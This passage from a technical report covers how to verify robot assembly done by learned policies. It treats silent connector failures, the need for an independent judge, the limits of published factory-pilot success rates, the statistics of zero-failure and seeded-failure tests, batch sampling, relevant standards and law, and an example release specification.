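A touch sensor can detect slip that can't be seen from the arm's travel alone. If the gripper moves 20.0 mm but the plug slips back 0.5 mm between the fingers, the plug has moved only 19.5 mm. Force measurements can also reveal misalignment early, as in the snap-joint experiments by Hayami and colleagues.

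Kumar and colleagues tested a contact microphone, which picks up vibration through solid parts. Its F1 for detecting a snap was 0.72, lower than that of joint velocity. If precision and recall were equal, a station that required a detected snap would reject 28 of every 100 good joints. A microphone may still help on a robot whose gears mask the snap from the joint sensors, but this result doesn't support relying on sound alone.

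*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* reports on a robot that inserted and soldered cables in an electric-motor factory. In two of 324 operations, the software that detects insertion signaled success too early, leaving the cable poorly seated. Both cables came loose during later handling, which was in effect an accidental pull test.

In one routine check, the factory hangs a 2.5 kg load (about 25 newtons) from the soldered cables for a minute, and an inspector then looks for cracks or disconnection. A separate test measures the electrical resistance between each pair of cables. It can find an open circuit but may miss a cable that touches its contact without being joined to it.

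Part variation makes it harder to choose the load for a connector's pull test. Suppose friction alone holds an unseated plug with 10 to 20 newtons, and an engaged clip holds at least 60. A 30-newton pull will then remove the unseated plug but not the clipped one. But if a tight plug within the drawing's limits raises the friction to 35 newtons, it will pass the same test without its clip engaged. The load has to exceed the highest friction that permitted parts can produce without damaging a good clip.

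### Why the judge should be independent

A camera that guides the policy is poorly suited to checking the finished assembly, because the policy may use that camera to decide when to stop. If the gripper hides part of the socket, a plug that is half a millimetre short can look fully seated from that angle. If the policy stops whenever the plug looks seated, every finished joint will look seated in that view, whether or not the clip has engaged. A judge that uses the same image cannot tell the good joints from the bad ones, even if it is a better model than the policy.

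The motor factory's camera images lacked the resolution to show clearly when a cable was stuck, so the engineers put a load cell under the motor to detect excessive force.

Shared training data can also make two models fail together. If the policy's demonstrations include half-seated plugs labelled as successes, a judge trained on the same recordings will learn to accept them. The link can be less obvious with general models. GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot in Tanaka's experiments and also helped label a fifth of RoboJev's training data, so RoboJev would not be a fully independent judge of that robot.

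If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of bad joints, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each check misses 10% of 1,000 bad joints. If their misses are uncorrelated, 10 bad joints pass both checks. With a correlation of 0.3, 37 pass, and with a correlation of 1, all 100 that pass the first check also pass the second.

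The peg experiments by Wu and colleagues offer some practical support for keeping the judge separate from the policy. The policy succeeded in 8 of 20 trials without touch readings and in 12 when they were added to its inputs. When it had no touch readings but was steered by the two verifiers, it succeeded in 16, though the difference between 12 and 16 could be chance. The verifiers were general models with no training on the task, but their judgements were not fully independent of the policy because they scored the predictions of a world model that had learned from the policy's demonstrations and trial runs.

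An independent judge may be much less accurate if it has never encountered the station's parts, as RoboJev was in unfamiliar laboratories. An engineer can train or calibrate the judge on the station's own joints without copying the policy's errors, as long as the labels come from pulling or opening the joints. The sample should include both parts from across the permitted range and half-seated plugs that passed the station check.

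## Factory pilots and what their success rates show

Several companies tried robots with learned policies on production lines in 2026 and published success rates. In every pilot below, the robot's maker or the factory supplied the figures. The results are good evidence that such robots can keep pace with a line, but none of the companies reported how many bad products passed the checks.

### Loading nuts at Xiaomi's car factory

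In March 2026, Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, reported that two humanoid robots had worked for three hours at a station for self-tapping nuts. According to Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*, the robots only moved nuts from an automatic feeder to a positioning fixture. The station then fastened the nuts to the car's floor panel by itself.

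The robots used a vision-language-action model further trained with reinforcement learning. Each nut has internal ridges, called splines, that must line up with a pin on the fixture. According to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026), the nut sits at a different angle in the gripper each time, and the magnetic pin pulls on it. The policy therefore had to handle a varying grip, but Xiaomi did not describe deliberately varying the nuts.

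The robots succeeded in 90.2% of attempts to install the nuts on both sides at once, and they kept up with the line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds. If the two sides fail independently, the success rate per nut is about 95% (0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90). Xiaomi did not publish the number of attempts. Three hours at 76 seconds per cycle would allow about 142, of which about 14 would have failed. With 142 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between 84% and 94%.

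By July the rate had risen to 98%, compared with the 99% "qualification rate" that TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) gives for human workers. A later stock exchange filing by Xiaomi confirms that the 98% also refers to both sides, but it is unclear whether the human figure does. If the human figure counts single nuts, the robots had matched people, since 98% per pair is about 99% per nut, but if it counts pairs, the robots still failed twice as often.

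Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi did not disclose the number of cycles, what counted as an error, or whether rework and human intervention affected the 98% success rate. No outsider has reviewed the figure. Chip.pl (2026) adds that nobody outside the company knows whether the rate would hold for weeks as batches of components change. It calculates that an eight-hour shift fits about 379 cycles, so a 98% success rate would mean almost eight failures per shift.

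Xiaomi Tech lists the typical failures from the March trial: nuts that jammed or went on incompletely because their splines did not line up with the pin, nuts that missed the pin, and nuts that fitted it loosely. A station can easily detect a missing nut, but a loosely fitted one is closer to a silent failure because it is in roughly the right place. The automatic fastening that follows may correct the fit, reject the nut or drive it in crooked. Xiaomi has not published the results of that step or any tests of the finished joints.

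The robot combines vision, touch and joint sensing to estimate the state of the assembly, and the same estimate is used to reward it during training. If the robot mistook a loose nut for a seated one, training would reward the error. Such mistakes would also raise the published success rate if Xiaomi used these estimates to count successes.

In the latest Xiaomi pilot, in November, two robots sorted side covers for the centre console for eight hours and five minutes, with two breaks to recharge, according to The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании*. The task involved no fastening. One robot dropped a cover, and a wheeled robot picked it up. The robots had to arrange the covers in a rack in the order of the cars on the line, and a cover in the wrong slot would be harder to notice than a dropped one. Xiaomi had reported 90%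 success at this task in July, but for the November shift it gave neither a success rate nor the number of parts or human interventions, according to Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026).

### Loading tablet testers

AGIBOT, a robot maker in Shanghai, has published much larger counts from a tablet factory in Nanchang owned by the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. According to AGIBOT's April announcement (AGIBOT, 2026), its G2 robots load and unload test stations there. They pick up tablets, place them in test fixtures with millimetre-level accuracy, and sort the good units from the defective ones. The robots don't join any parts, so their success rate is not evidence about the quality of assembled joints.

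AGIBOT (2026) claimed a success rate of 99.99% over 64,828 tasks during a six-day livestream in June, in which the line produced 17,625 tablets. The company did not define a task or a success. There were about 3.7 tasks per tablet, so a task was presumably one step, such as placing a tablet in a fixture. If AGIBOT rounded the rate to the nearest 0.01%, between four and nine tasks failed. If each failure affected a different tablet, roughly 230 to 510 tablets per million were affected.

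Zhang (2026), in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, describes one of the failures, in which a robot lost its connection to a tester, two tablets ended up stacked together, and someone had to step in. The robot reported the fault, switched to another station and resumed work about two minutes later. Engineers had already fixed about 60 other problems since the first trials in December, including sensor errors that led to collisions and commands that never arrived. The failures described here all stop the work or leave an obvious trace.

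At this station, a silent failure could be a defective tablet among the good ones, or a tablet that the robot damaged after testing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the robots told good products from bad with 100% success. But Zhang's description suggests that the test equipment made this decision and the robots only carried it out. If so, a robot would put a defective tablet with the good ones whenever the tester passed it, and the sorting task would still count as a success.

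### The run of 2,283 tasks

CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that one G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error during an earlier livestream from the same factory. Yi's *Rare marathon livestream proves China’s smart factory robot ready to work, dependably*, a Xinhua news agency report on the same event, describes "no major failure" and a success rate above 99.5%. That rate would allow up to 11 of the 2,283 tasks to fail.

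AGIBOT's own April announcement gives a figure of "over 99%" in continuous operation, while the version distributed by the newswire AAP gives "over 99.9%". Both figures may cover a longer period than the livestream, since the robots had by then worked for more than 140 hours. Still, it is unclear whether "zero errors" means that every task succeeded or that no error stopped the robot.

The meaning of "task" is also uncertain. CnTechPost reports that a single operation takes 18 to 20 seconds, so at most 1,600 fit into eight hours. Some operations must therefore have included more than one task.

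The same result has since appeared under another company's name. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) attributes 2,283 error-free tasks in eight hours to a G2 from "PIABOT Robotics", and Gasgoo's *PIA Automation's G2 Robot rolls off mass production line* attributes them to a G2 from PIA Automation. The task count, duration and robot name all match, so these reports almost certainly describe one run and are not independent confirmation.

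### What a success rate leaves out

A reported success rate limits the escape rate, the share of all assemblies that are bad and pass every check, only if someone established the true outcomes. Suppose a company reports 98% success for 10,000 assemblies:

| Who judged the assemblies | The 200 reported failures | Possible silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who examined every joint | Bad joints | At most 200 |
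| The station check | Assemblies the check rejected | Any number among the 9,800 that passed |

If successes are counted by the station check, an engineer could raise the success rate to 99.99% by loosening the check's limits, which would probably increase silent failures. A higher rate therefore shows that the joints improved only if the method of judging them was sound and stayed the same.

One company in Xinhua's article reports the robot's performance separately from the quality of the product. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, claims that its robots separated pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time and that more than 98% of the resulting sewing met quality standards. It limits both figures to one type of product and fabric. The second figure doesn't establish an escape rate, because Aitu doesn't report whether the factory caught the remaining work, less than 2%, before it left the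 line. By contrast, for PIA Automation's trial of a G2 tapping holes in aluminium seat-belt parts, the article gives a cycle time but no figure for the quality of the threads.

The electric-motor factory described in the previous section ran a much smaller trial but published more useful data, because its report includes the two poorly seated cables that the software accepted. Two such errors in 324 operations is a rate of 0.6%, though the result is also consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. Companies that report only a success rate don't tell customers how often their software accepts a bad assembly.

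### How much an error-free run can show

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability R and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row all succeed is then Rⁿ. A clean run is strong evidence that the true success rate is better than R if such a run would be unlikely at R. For a confidence level C, "unlikely" means a probability of at most 1 − C, so the shortest sufficient run satisfies

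Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

and n is rounded up to a whole number. To show a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so an engineer needs 299 successes without a failure.

That test would apply to a target in the Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, a template for planning robot deployments. Its sample entry sets a target success rate of at least 99% for a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs and unplugs them. A shorter trial, such as 100 insertions without a failure, would support only a rate above about 97%.

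The formula also works in the other direction. For a clean run of 2,283 tasks,

R = 0.05^(1/2283) = 0.9987

so the run supports an error rate below about 0.13%, or 1,300 per million. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.13%. It means that if the true rate were 0.13% or higher, a clean run of this length would happen no more than 5% of the time. If 11 tasks failed, as Yi's figure allows, the limit rises to about 0.8%, six times as high.

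For the June livestream, a similar calculation that allows for nine failures gives a limit of about 0.024% per task and 0.09% per tablet. The per-tablet figure is easier to defend because tasks on the same tablet are not independent. A tablet that sits crooked in its fixture after one step may well cause trouble in the next.

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, has set a stricter standard, writing that a real factory needs a 100% success rate across 10,000 tasks (Zhang and Xing, 2026, *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*). A robot that met this standard could still have an error rate of up to 0.03%, or 300 per million, at the same confidence level. At 379 cycles per shift, the test would take 27 shifts.

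These limits apply only to the errors that someone counted. If the 2,283 tasks were connector insertions and the station check judged them, 0.13% would be the upper limit on how often the check rejects a joint. To set a similar limit on silent failures, someone would have to examine the clip in every joint that passed. Showing that the escape rate is below 10 per million would require examining about 300,000 joints, or nearly 800 shifts' output at Xiaomi's pace, and finding no bad ones.

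### Seeding failures to test a detector

An engineer can reduce this work by testing the detector separately on joints made defective on purpose. In the formula, a "failure" then means a silent failure that the detector misses. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of silent failures, the engineer needs to test it on 299 of these joints, and it must flag all of them.

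A seeded bad joint counts as a silent failure only if it passes the station check. If the check rejects a third of the bad joints the engineer makes, getting 299 usable ones will take about 450 attempts.

The result can be combined with a second test. Suppose inspectors open 600 joints that passed the station check and find none of them bad. This supports a silent-failure rate below 0.5% before the detector. If the detector then misses fewer than 1% of those failures, the escape rate is below

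0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 50 per million. Each of the two results has up to a 5% chance of being misleading, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Showing the same limit directly, at 90% confidence, would take about 46,000 examined joints instead of about 900.

Even a good detector will often fail the zero-miss rule. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of flagging all 299 silent failures. An engineer who expects an occasional miss can plan a longer test, in which one miss among 473 seeded failures supports the same conclusion. The engineer has to choose the length beforehand, because extending the test after each miss until the detector passes would invalidate the confidence level.

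The main weakness is that the seeded failures may not resemble natural ones. If all 299 plugs stop half a millimetre short in the same socket, the test shows that the detector can find that fault in that socket, but provides little evidence that it can find a cracked clip or a wrong seal. A better set would include several kinds of fault at several degrees of severity, especially near misses, in parts from across the permitted range. Even then, the 1% limit applies to the mix of faults the engineer chose, which may differ from the mix the line produces.

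### Why one batch says little about the next

Parts from the same batch share a mould, a material and often a period of tool wear, so their dimensions tend to be off in the same direction. If the first socket in a batch is unusually deep, the next thousand probably are too. The zero-failure formula requires independent samples of the line's future production, and joints made from the same batch are not independent.

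In a hypothetical example, one batch in 20 has sockets deep enough that 18% of the joints fail silently, and the other batches cause no failures. A factory tests its robot on 2,283 joints from a single batch, opens every one and finds no bad joint. The probability of this result is 95%, because 19 in 20 batches cause no failures. Averaged over all batches, the failure rate is 0.05 × 0.18, or 0.9%, about seven times the 0.13% upper limit that the formula gives for this test.

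Testing another 10,000 joints from that batch would not help, because the factory has still sampled only one batch. To learn about batches, it has to count batches, and the same formula gives the number it needs. If n is the number of batches that the factory picks at random and R is the share of harmless ones:

| Share of batches that cause failures | Batches needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
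|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

None of the companies reported how many batches of parts their robots handled. A three-hour trial at Xiaomi's nut station used at most a few hundred nuts, which could easily have come from one box. AGIBOT's 17,625 tablets may have included more variation, but loading a tablet into a tester depends less on the tablet's outer dimensions than seating a plug depends on the socket's depth. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) lists the handling of part variation among the details Xiaomi had not released after the March trial.

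Changing the policy causes a similar problem. CnTechPost reports that AGIBOT's robot needs up to four hours of retraining when the line switches to another product. The retrained policy may handle the same part differently, so an error-free run by the old policy can't simply be added to a run by the new one. Xiaomi improved its software for four months between its two nut-loading figures, so the count for the July version has to start from zero.

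### Sampling by batch, supplier and tolerance limit

Spreading a test over many batches can make it more informative with fewer joints. In the example with deep sockets, opening 16 joints from a bad batch gives a 96% chance of finding a silent failure. Opening 16 joints from each of 59 batches takes 944 joints, fewer than half of the 2,283 in the single-batch test. It gives about a 94% chance of finding at least one silent failure, compared with 5% for the single-batch test.

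The batches have to come from different periods. Fifty-nine boxes from the same week might all come from one moulding run and would then count as a single batch, even if the boxes were labelled as different batches. If a factory receives one batch a week, 59 batches take more than a year to arrive, so an engineer may want to ask the supplier for samples kept from earlier production.

Each supplier's parts need a separate sample too. If a second supplier makes 10% of the sockets, a random sample of 300 joints contains only about 30 with its sockets. Even if all 30 joints are good, they support only the claim that the failure rate for that supplier is below about 10%. The engineer can instead test equal numbers from both suppliers and weight each supplier's failure rate by its share of production to estimate the line's overall rate. If one supplier uses several moulds, the same reasoning applies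 to each mould.

Random sampling rarely pairs parts at the extremes of their tolerance ranges. If one plug in 100 is close to its maximum width and one socket in 100 is close to its minimum, such a pair occurs in one joint in 10,000. A random run of 2,283 joints has about an 80% chance of containing no such pair. The engineer therefore has to select these parts, by measuring a large stock or ordering parts made to the limits.

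Three properties that matter, such as plug width, socket depth and clip stiffness, give eight combinations of high and low limits. Testing 59 joints for each combination takes 472 joints and, if none is bad, supports a silent-failure rate below 5% for every combination. A 5% rate would be far too high for the whole line, but it may be acceptable for a combination that occurs once in 10,000 joints, because it would add at most five escapes per million. If a whole batch is moulded close to the limit, that combination is no longer rare while the batch lasts, and the engineer needs either a longer test or a tighter limit on the parts.

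## What standards and release tests can require

None of the companies in the factory pilots published a test of how many bad products their checks let through, and few existing rules would require them to run one. The closest requirements come from a German guideline on screw joints, quality rules for medical devices, and European law on machinery and AI. These apply to different companies, and the European laws mostly cover injuries caused by the machine, not the quality of what it assembles.

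### Grading screw joints by risk

VDI/VDE's *Mindestanforderungen zum Einsatz von Schraubsystemen und -werkzeugen* (2012), a guideline from two German engineering associations, covers all threaded joints in vehicle manufacture, component manufacture and repair. It sorts joints into three categories by the consequence of failure. A failure in category A endangers life, one in category B leaves the vehicle stranded, and one in category C is not critical. For each category, it sets minimum requirements for the tightening tool and for detecting errors. VDI (2015) extended the scheme to machinery, industrial plant and flanges on pressurised equipment.

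A guideline isn't law, so a supplier usually has to follow it only if a customer's contract requires it. It does concern product quality, since its purpose is reliable joints. The requirements apply regardless of the technology, whether a fixed program or a learned policy positions the screw. They don't apply to plugs and clips, although an engineer could grade connectors the same way.

Even for screws, users must gather much of the evidence about a learned policy themselves, because the VDI/VDE guideline excludes statistical evaluation, documentation and process safety from its scope. Meeting a minimum requirement for error detection also doesn't prove that a joint is good, because a screw can be within both its torque and angle limits and still have too little clamp load.

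The grading also does not allow damage caused by a component to affect the category of its joint. Suppose a screw holds a cover over a control unit. If the cover comes loose, water gets in and the car stops. On a strict reading, the screw's category depends on the loose cover and not on the stopped car. This keeps the grading manageable, but an engineer deciding how thoroughly to test a policy should also consider consequences such as the stopped car.

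### Validating a process when nobody checks the result

Makers of medical devices have a more direct duty. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, their international quality standard, requires them to validate any production or service process where the output "cannot be or is not verified by subsequent monitoring or measurement" and defects therefore appear only in use. Validating a process means showing in advance that it consistently produces the planned result.

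This description fits silent failures closely. In the connector example, an engineer could verify the clip by pulling on the plug. But if the station measures only force and travel, nobody has verified the clip, so the words "or is not" bring the process within the clause. The aerospace counterpart, *8.5.1.2 Validation and Control of Special Processes*, covers only output that "cannot be verified". A company could argue that this excludes a joint it can inspect but never does.

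Under the ISO clause, the manufacturer must document how it approves the process, qualifies equipment and staff, and decides whether results are acceptable. It must also use statistical techniques where appropriate. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, so the clause doesn't impose a maximum escape rate.

In the United States, these requirements have legal force. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation*, the agency's rules for device makers have incorporated ISO 13485:2016 since 2 February 2026. Certification to the standard doesn't exempt a company from inspection. Inspectors can also now read supplier audit reports, which the old rules shielded. Those reports could show that a manufacturer knew about a change of mould or material and did not test its effect.

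A company may rely on verification if it can fully inspect or test the output, according to an FDA official's explanation reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. If that would mean destroying or using the product, the company has to validate the process. A pull test that a good clip survives would therefore verify that the plug holds. A screw's clamp load is much harder to verify after tightening, so a device maker would normally have to validate the tightening process.

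The consultancy Oriel STAT A MATRIX notes that neither the FDA nor the standard gives much instruction on how to validate. Both defer to guidance from an international group of regulators. MedDeviceGuide describes this 2004 guidance as widely used but not legally binding, and says its topics include sample sizes, revalidation and three stages of qualification.

These stages are easy to adapt to a learned policy. For installation qualification, an engineer would record the policy version, the gripper, the camera positions and the station limits. Operational qualification would test parts at the limits of their tolerances, and performance qualification would test ordinary parts from many batches at production speed. A carmaker could follow the same stages, although ISO 13485 doesn't require it to.

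### Machine safety law

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Most of its duties fall on the machine's manufacturer, which can be a factory that builds a robot cell for its own use. The machine must be safe for people and, where relevant, for animals, property and the environment.

Under these rules, dropping a plug can be a more serious failure than leaving it half a millimetre short of fully seated, which normally breaks none of them. Control systems must prevent hazardous situations, and designers must pay particular attention to pieces that the machine could drop or throw. A machine that changes its own behaviour or works with varying autonomy must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.

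The European Union requires stricter assessment, involving an outside body, for self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A network that stops the arm when a person reaches into the cell could be one of these systems, but an insertion policy would not be unless it also protected people.

The regulation covers a badly assembled product if the product is itself a machine. The maker of a power saw, for example, must ensure that the saw's parts and joints withstand the stresses of use, no matter who or what assembled them. The regulation excludes cars, which have their own approval rules.

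The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some AI safety components in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed this group in July 2026. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation or quality control doesn't count as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, this exclusion takes effect on 2 August 2028.

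A policy that plugs in a kettle's indicator light should be excluded. A detector that makes the final check on an airbag connector is a harder case. If it misses an unseated plug, the airbag may fail to inflate, so the detector's failure could be said to endanger people. But the detector is part of the production line, not the car, and the danger arises only through the product. Even if a court accepted that the detector's failure endangers people, the detector would be high-risk only if it also met the act's other conditions.

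The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028, and those for a separate list of uses, such as biometric identification, on 2 December 2027. The Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, also by August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

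### After retraining or a change of supplier

Whether the law requires a new test for a retrained policy depends on which rule applies. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, it depends on whether the change is a "substantial modification", meaning a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require new protection, either guards or devices that require altering the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties.

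Retraining could qualify if the new policy swings the arm into an area where people walk and the cell needs a new light curtain wired into its safety controls. It doesn't qualify if the new policy leaves ten times as many plugs unseated but moves as safely as before. A change of socket supplier would rarely qualify, because the machine itself hasn't changed.

The regulation may still help an engineer trace the cause of bad joints. It requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software, so there should be a record of when someone replaced the robot's policy.

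Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market before the duties begin can stay there unchanged, but the full duties apply once their design changes significantly. Whether retraining on a few hundred new demonstrations counts as a significant change is debatable. Switching to a different socket supplier doesn't change the AI system's design, so it doesn't trigger the duties.

ISO 13485 gives the strongest grounds for a retest. Slides from BSI, the British standards body, quote its clause on software used in quality management. Companies must validate such software before first use and, "as appropriate", after changes to the software or its application, with effort proportionate to the risk. A detector used to decide whether to release a product seems to fall within this clause. A new supplier arguably changes the detector's application, because the detector has never measured that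 supplier's parts.

The software clause applies less clearly to the policy that makes the joint, but the duty to validate the process has much the same effect, because a test of the old policy doesn't validate the retrained one. The aerospace clause is more explicit and requires companies to determine the conditions under which an approval remains valid.

### Qualifying the station check

A release test can't be more reliable than the measurements behind it, so an engineer has to test the station check first. A catalogue at Standards.ie lists German guidelines on related topics, including proving that an inspection process is suitable and testing the capability of fastening machines. The invented examples below show what a test of the station check should establish for a connector.

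The engineer can begin by measuring the same joint many times, removing the product from its fixture and putting it back between readings. Suppose the station measures how far the plug has travelled, and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. If a seated plug averages 20.00 mm and an unseated one 19.50 mm, a limit at 19.75 mm is more than 12 standard deviations from each average, so the check will almost never misclassify this joint.

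The calculation changes when the sockets vary. If the position of the socket in its housing has a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, the total is

√(0.02² + 0.2²) = 0.201 mm

The limit is now only 1.24 standard deviations from each average. The check passes about 11% of the unseated plugs and rejects 11% of the good ones, although its sensor is as precise as before. Repeated measurements therefore have to include joints from across the permitted range. Here, the engineer could largely solve the problem by measuring from the rim of the socket rather than from a fixed point on the station.

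Next, the engineer compares the station's check with an independent inspection. The inspector should not see the station's results, and a second inspector should judge some of the same joints to show how reliable the first inspector's judgments are. Overall agreement is a poor measure when bad joints are rare. If 10 of 1,000 joints are bad and the station passes all 1,000, its results still match the inspector's 99% of the time.

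Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the station that passes everything, both are 0.99, so kappa is 0. A better check that catches eight of the ten bad joints and rejects five good ones agrees with the inspector 99.3% of the time. Its kappa is about 0.69. For a release decision, recall and the false-alarm rate are still more useful, because they separate the two kinds of error.

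Once the check is in use, an operator can run a known-bad part through the line at the start of every shift, such as a plug with a spacer that stops it half a millimetre short. If the station passes it, the operator holds back everything made since the station last rejected the test part. With one test per 400 joints, that is at most about 400 products.

This routine detects a broken camera or a limit that someone has changed, but it is a weak test of recall. A check that misses 10% of such plugs still has a 35% chance of catching the test part ten shifts in a row. The test part also needs replacing, because repeated insertion wears its surfaces and can change the insertion force. A second detector needs its own known-bad parts that pass the station check.

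### A release specification for a connector station

The specification below is an example invented for this report, and no standard prescribes its numbers. A learned policy inserts the plug, the station checks force and travel, and a second detector judges every joint that passes the station's check. The friction of a plug without its clip can reach 35 newtons, and a good clip holds at least 60 newtons.

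| Item | Requirement for release |
|---|---|
| Permitted parts | Plug width 9.95 to 10.05 mm, socket opening 10.05 to 10.15 mm, socket position within 0.4 mm of nominal, clip stiffness within 15% of nominal, two named suppliers |
| Independent measure of seating | The plug withstands a 45 N pull, and an inspector who cuts open the housing finds the clip behind its edge |
| Ordinary parts | 600 joints that passed the station check, ten from each of 60 batches, with none bad |
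| Parts at the tolerance limits | 59 passed joints for each of eight combinations of tight or loose fit, shallow or deep socket, and soft or stiff clip, with none bad |
| Seeded bad joints | 480 that pass the station check, of which the second detector misses at most one |
| False alarms | The second detector flags at most five of the 1,072 good joints from the tests on ordinary and limit parts |

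The ordinary and seeded joints together support an escape rate below 50 per million when analyzed with the methods in the previous section. The false-alarm result supports a rate below 1%, or up to 30 unnecessary inspections on a line making 3,000 joints a day.

The limit on escapes assumes that bad joints don't cluster in particular batches. If one batch in 20 had deep sockets and 18% of its joints failed silently, as in the previous section, the line would have about a 7% chance of passing the 600-joint test. Its escape rate would be 90 per million, even if the second detector missed only 1% of silent failures.

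The 480 seeded joints consist of 20 for each combination of parts and each of three faults: a plug 0.2 mm short, a plug 0.5 mm short, and a fully inserted plug with a broken clip. If the station check rejects a third of the bad joints, the engineer has to make 720 to get 480 that pass. The inspector must also confirm that each one is bad, because the clip may still hold on some plugs that are 0.2 mm short.

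A detector that relies on a camera and the final insertion depth could miss nearly all of the 160 joints with broken clips, because the plug looks fully inserted. To pass the test, the station would probably need to pull on the plug or reliably detect the snap.

Like the zero-miss rule for detectors, the 600-joint test rejects some policies that are good enough. A policy with one silent failure per 1,000 passed joints has a 45% chance of failing the test.

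Some later events invalidate parts of the evidence, so the specification lists what each one requires:

| Event | Required retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Ordinary parts and tolerance limits; seeded joints too if the second detector uses the robot's motion or force |
| New supplier, mould or material | All tests that used the old parts, repeated with the new ones |
| New limits in the station check | Recalculation from stored readings, with new seeded joints if too few still pass |
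| New camera, gripper or force sensor | Repeated measurements and seeded joints, plus both policy tests if the policy uses the new equipment |
| A bad joint discovered after release | Reproduction of the fault and its addition to the seeded set |

If an engineer loosens the force limit, some seeded joints that the station previously rejected will now pass. Stored readings show which ones, so the engineer can calculate the second detector's recall on this new group without making every joint again.

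Frequent retraining also raises the chance that an unreliable policy passes the release test by luck. A policy with a silent-failure rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of passing the 600-joint test. If engineers retrain it ten times without lowering that rate, and test every version, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The factory should therefore record every failed test and require an explanation of what changed before the next attempt. Releasing fewer, larger updates also reduces the risk.

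### Cost, and the case for inspecting everything

If opening and recording a joint takes five minutes, the 1,072 joints in the example would take 89 hours. If making and confirming a seeded joint takes ten minutes, the 720 seeded joints would take another 120 hours. One person would need more than five weeks to do both. The factory would also have to order parts made to the tolerance limits and write off the products that the inspector cuts open.

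One objection to the policy test is that inspecting every joint would make it unnecessary. If a device pulls each plug with 45 newtons, an unseated plug comes out regardless of which policy inserted it or which supplier made the socket. Retraining would then require no new evidence about seating. At three seconds per pull, inspecting 3,000 joints a day takes 2.5 hours of station time, which adds up to the 209 hours of the release test after 84 days. But the release test has to be repeated after each major change, and the pulls may barely delay production if the station has time to spare.

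For a connector, this objection is largely right about seating, so the engineer should spend more of the effort on qualifying the pull tester. The tester's grip might slip on the cable and apply only 20 newtons, for instance, so it also needs to be tested with known-bad plugs.

But the inspection has to measure the property in the specification. A pull test doesn't reveal the wrong seal, and a final-torque reading on every screw isn't full inspection, because it leaves the clamp load unknown. For those faults, the factory still needs another test or evidence about the process.

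No inspection catches every bad joint, so the policy's quality still affects the customer. If retraining raises the silent-failure rate from 0.5% to 5%, an inspection with 99% recall lets through 500 bad joints per million instead of 50. A small policy test before each release and a count of the joints the pull tester rejects would together reveal such a jump.

Regulators may not fully accept the objection. BONEZONE's *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, a trade article, concludes from a 1996 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that even a fully inspected process seems to need validation, though it grants that an exemption would seem logical. The notice predates the current FDA rule, but the agency considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. A device maker that wants to rely on inspection alone should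 therefore settle the question with the regulator before dropping the policy test.
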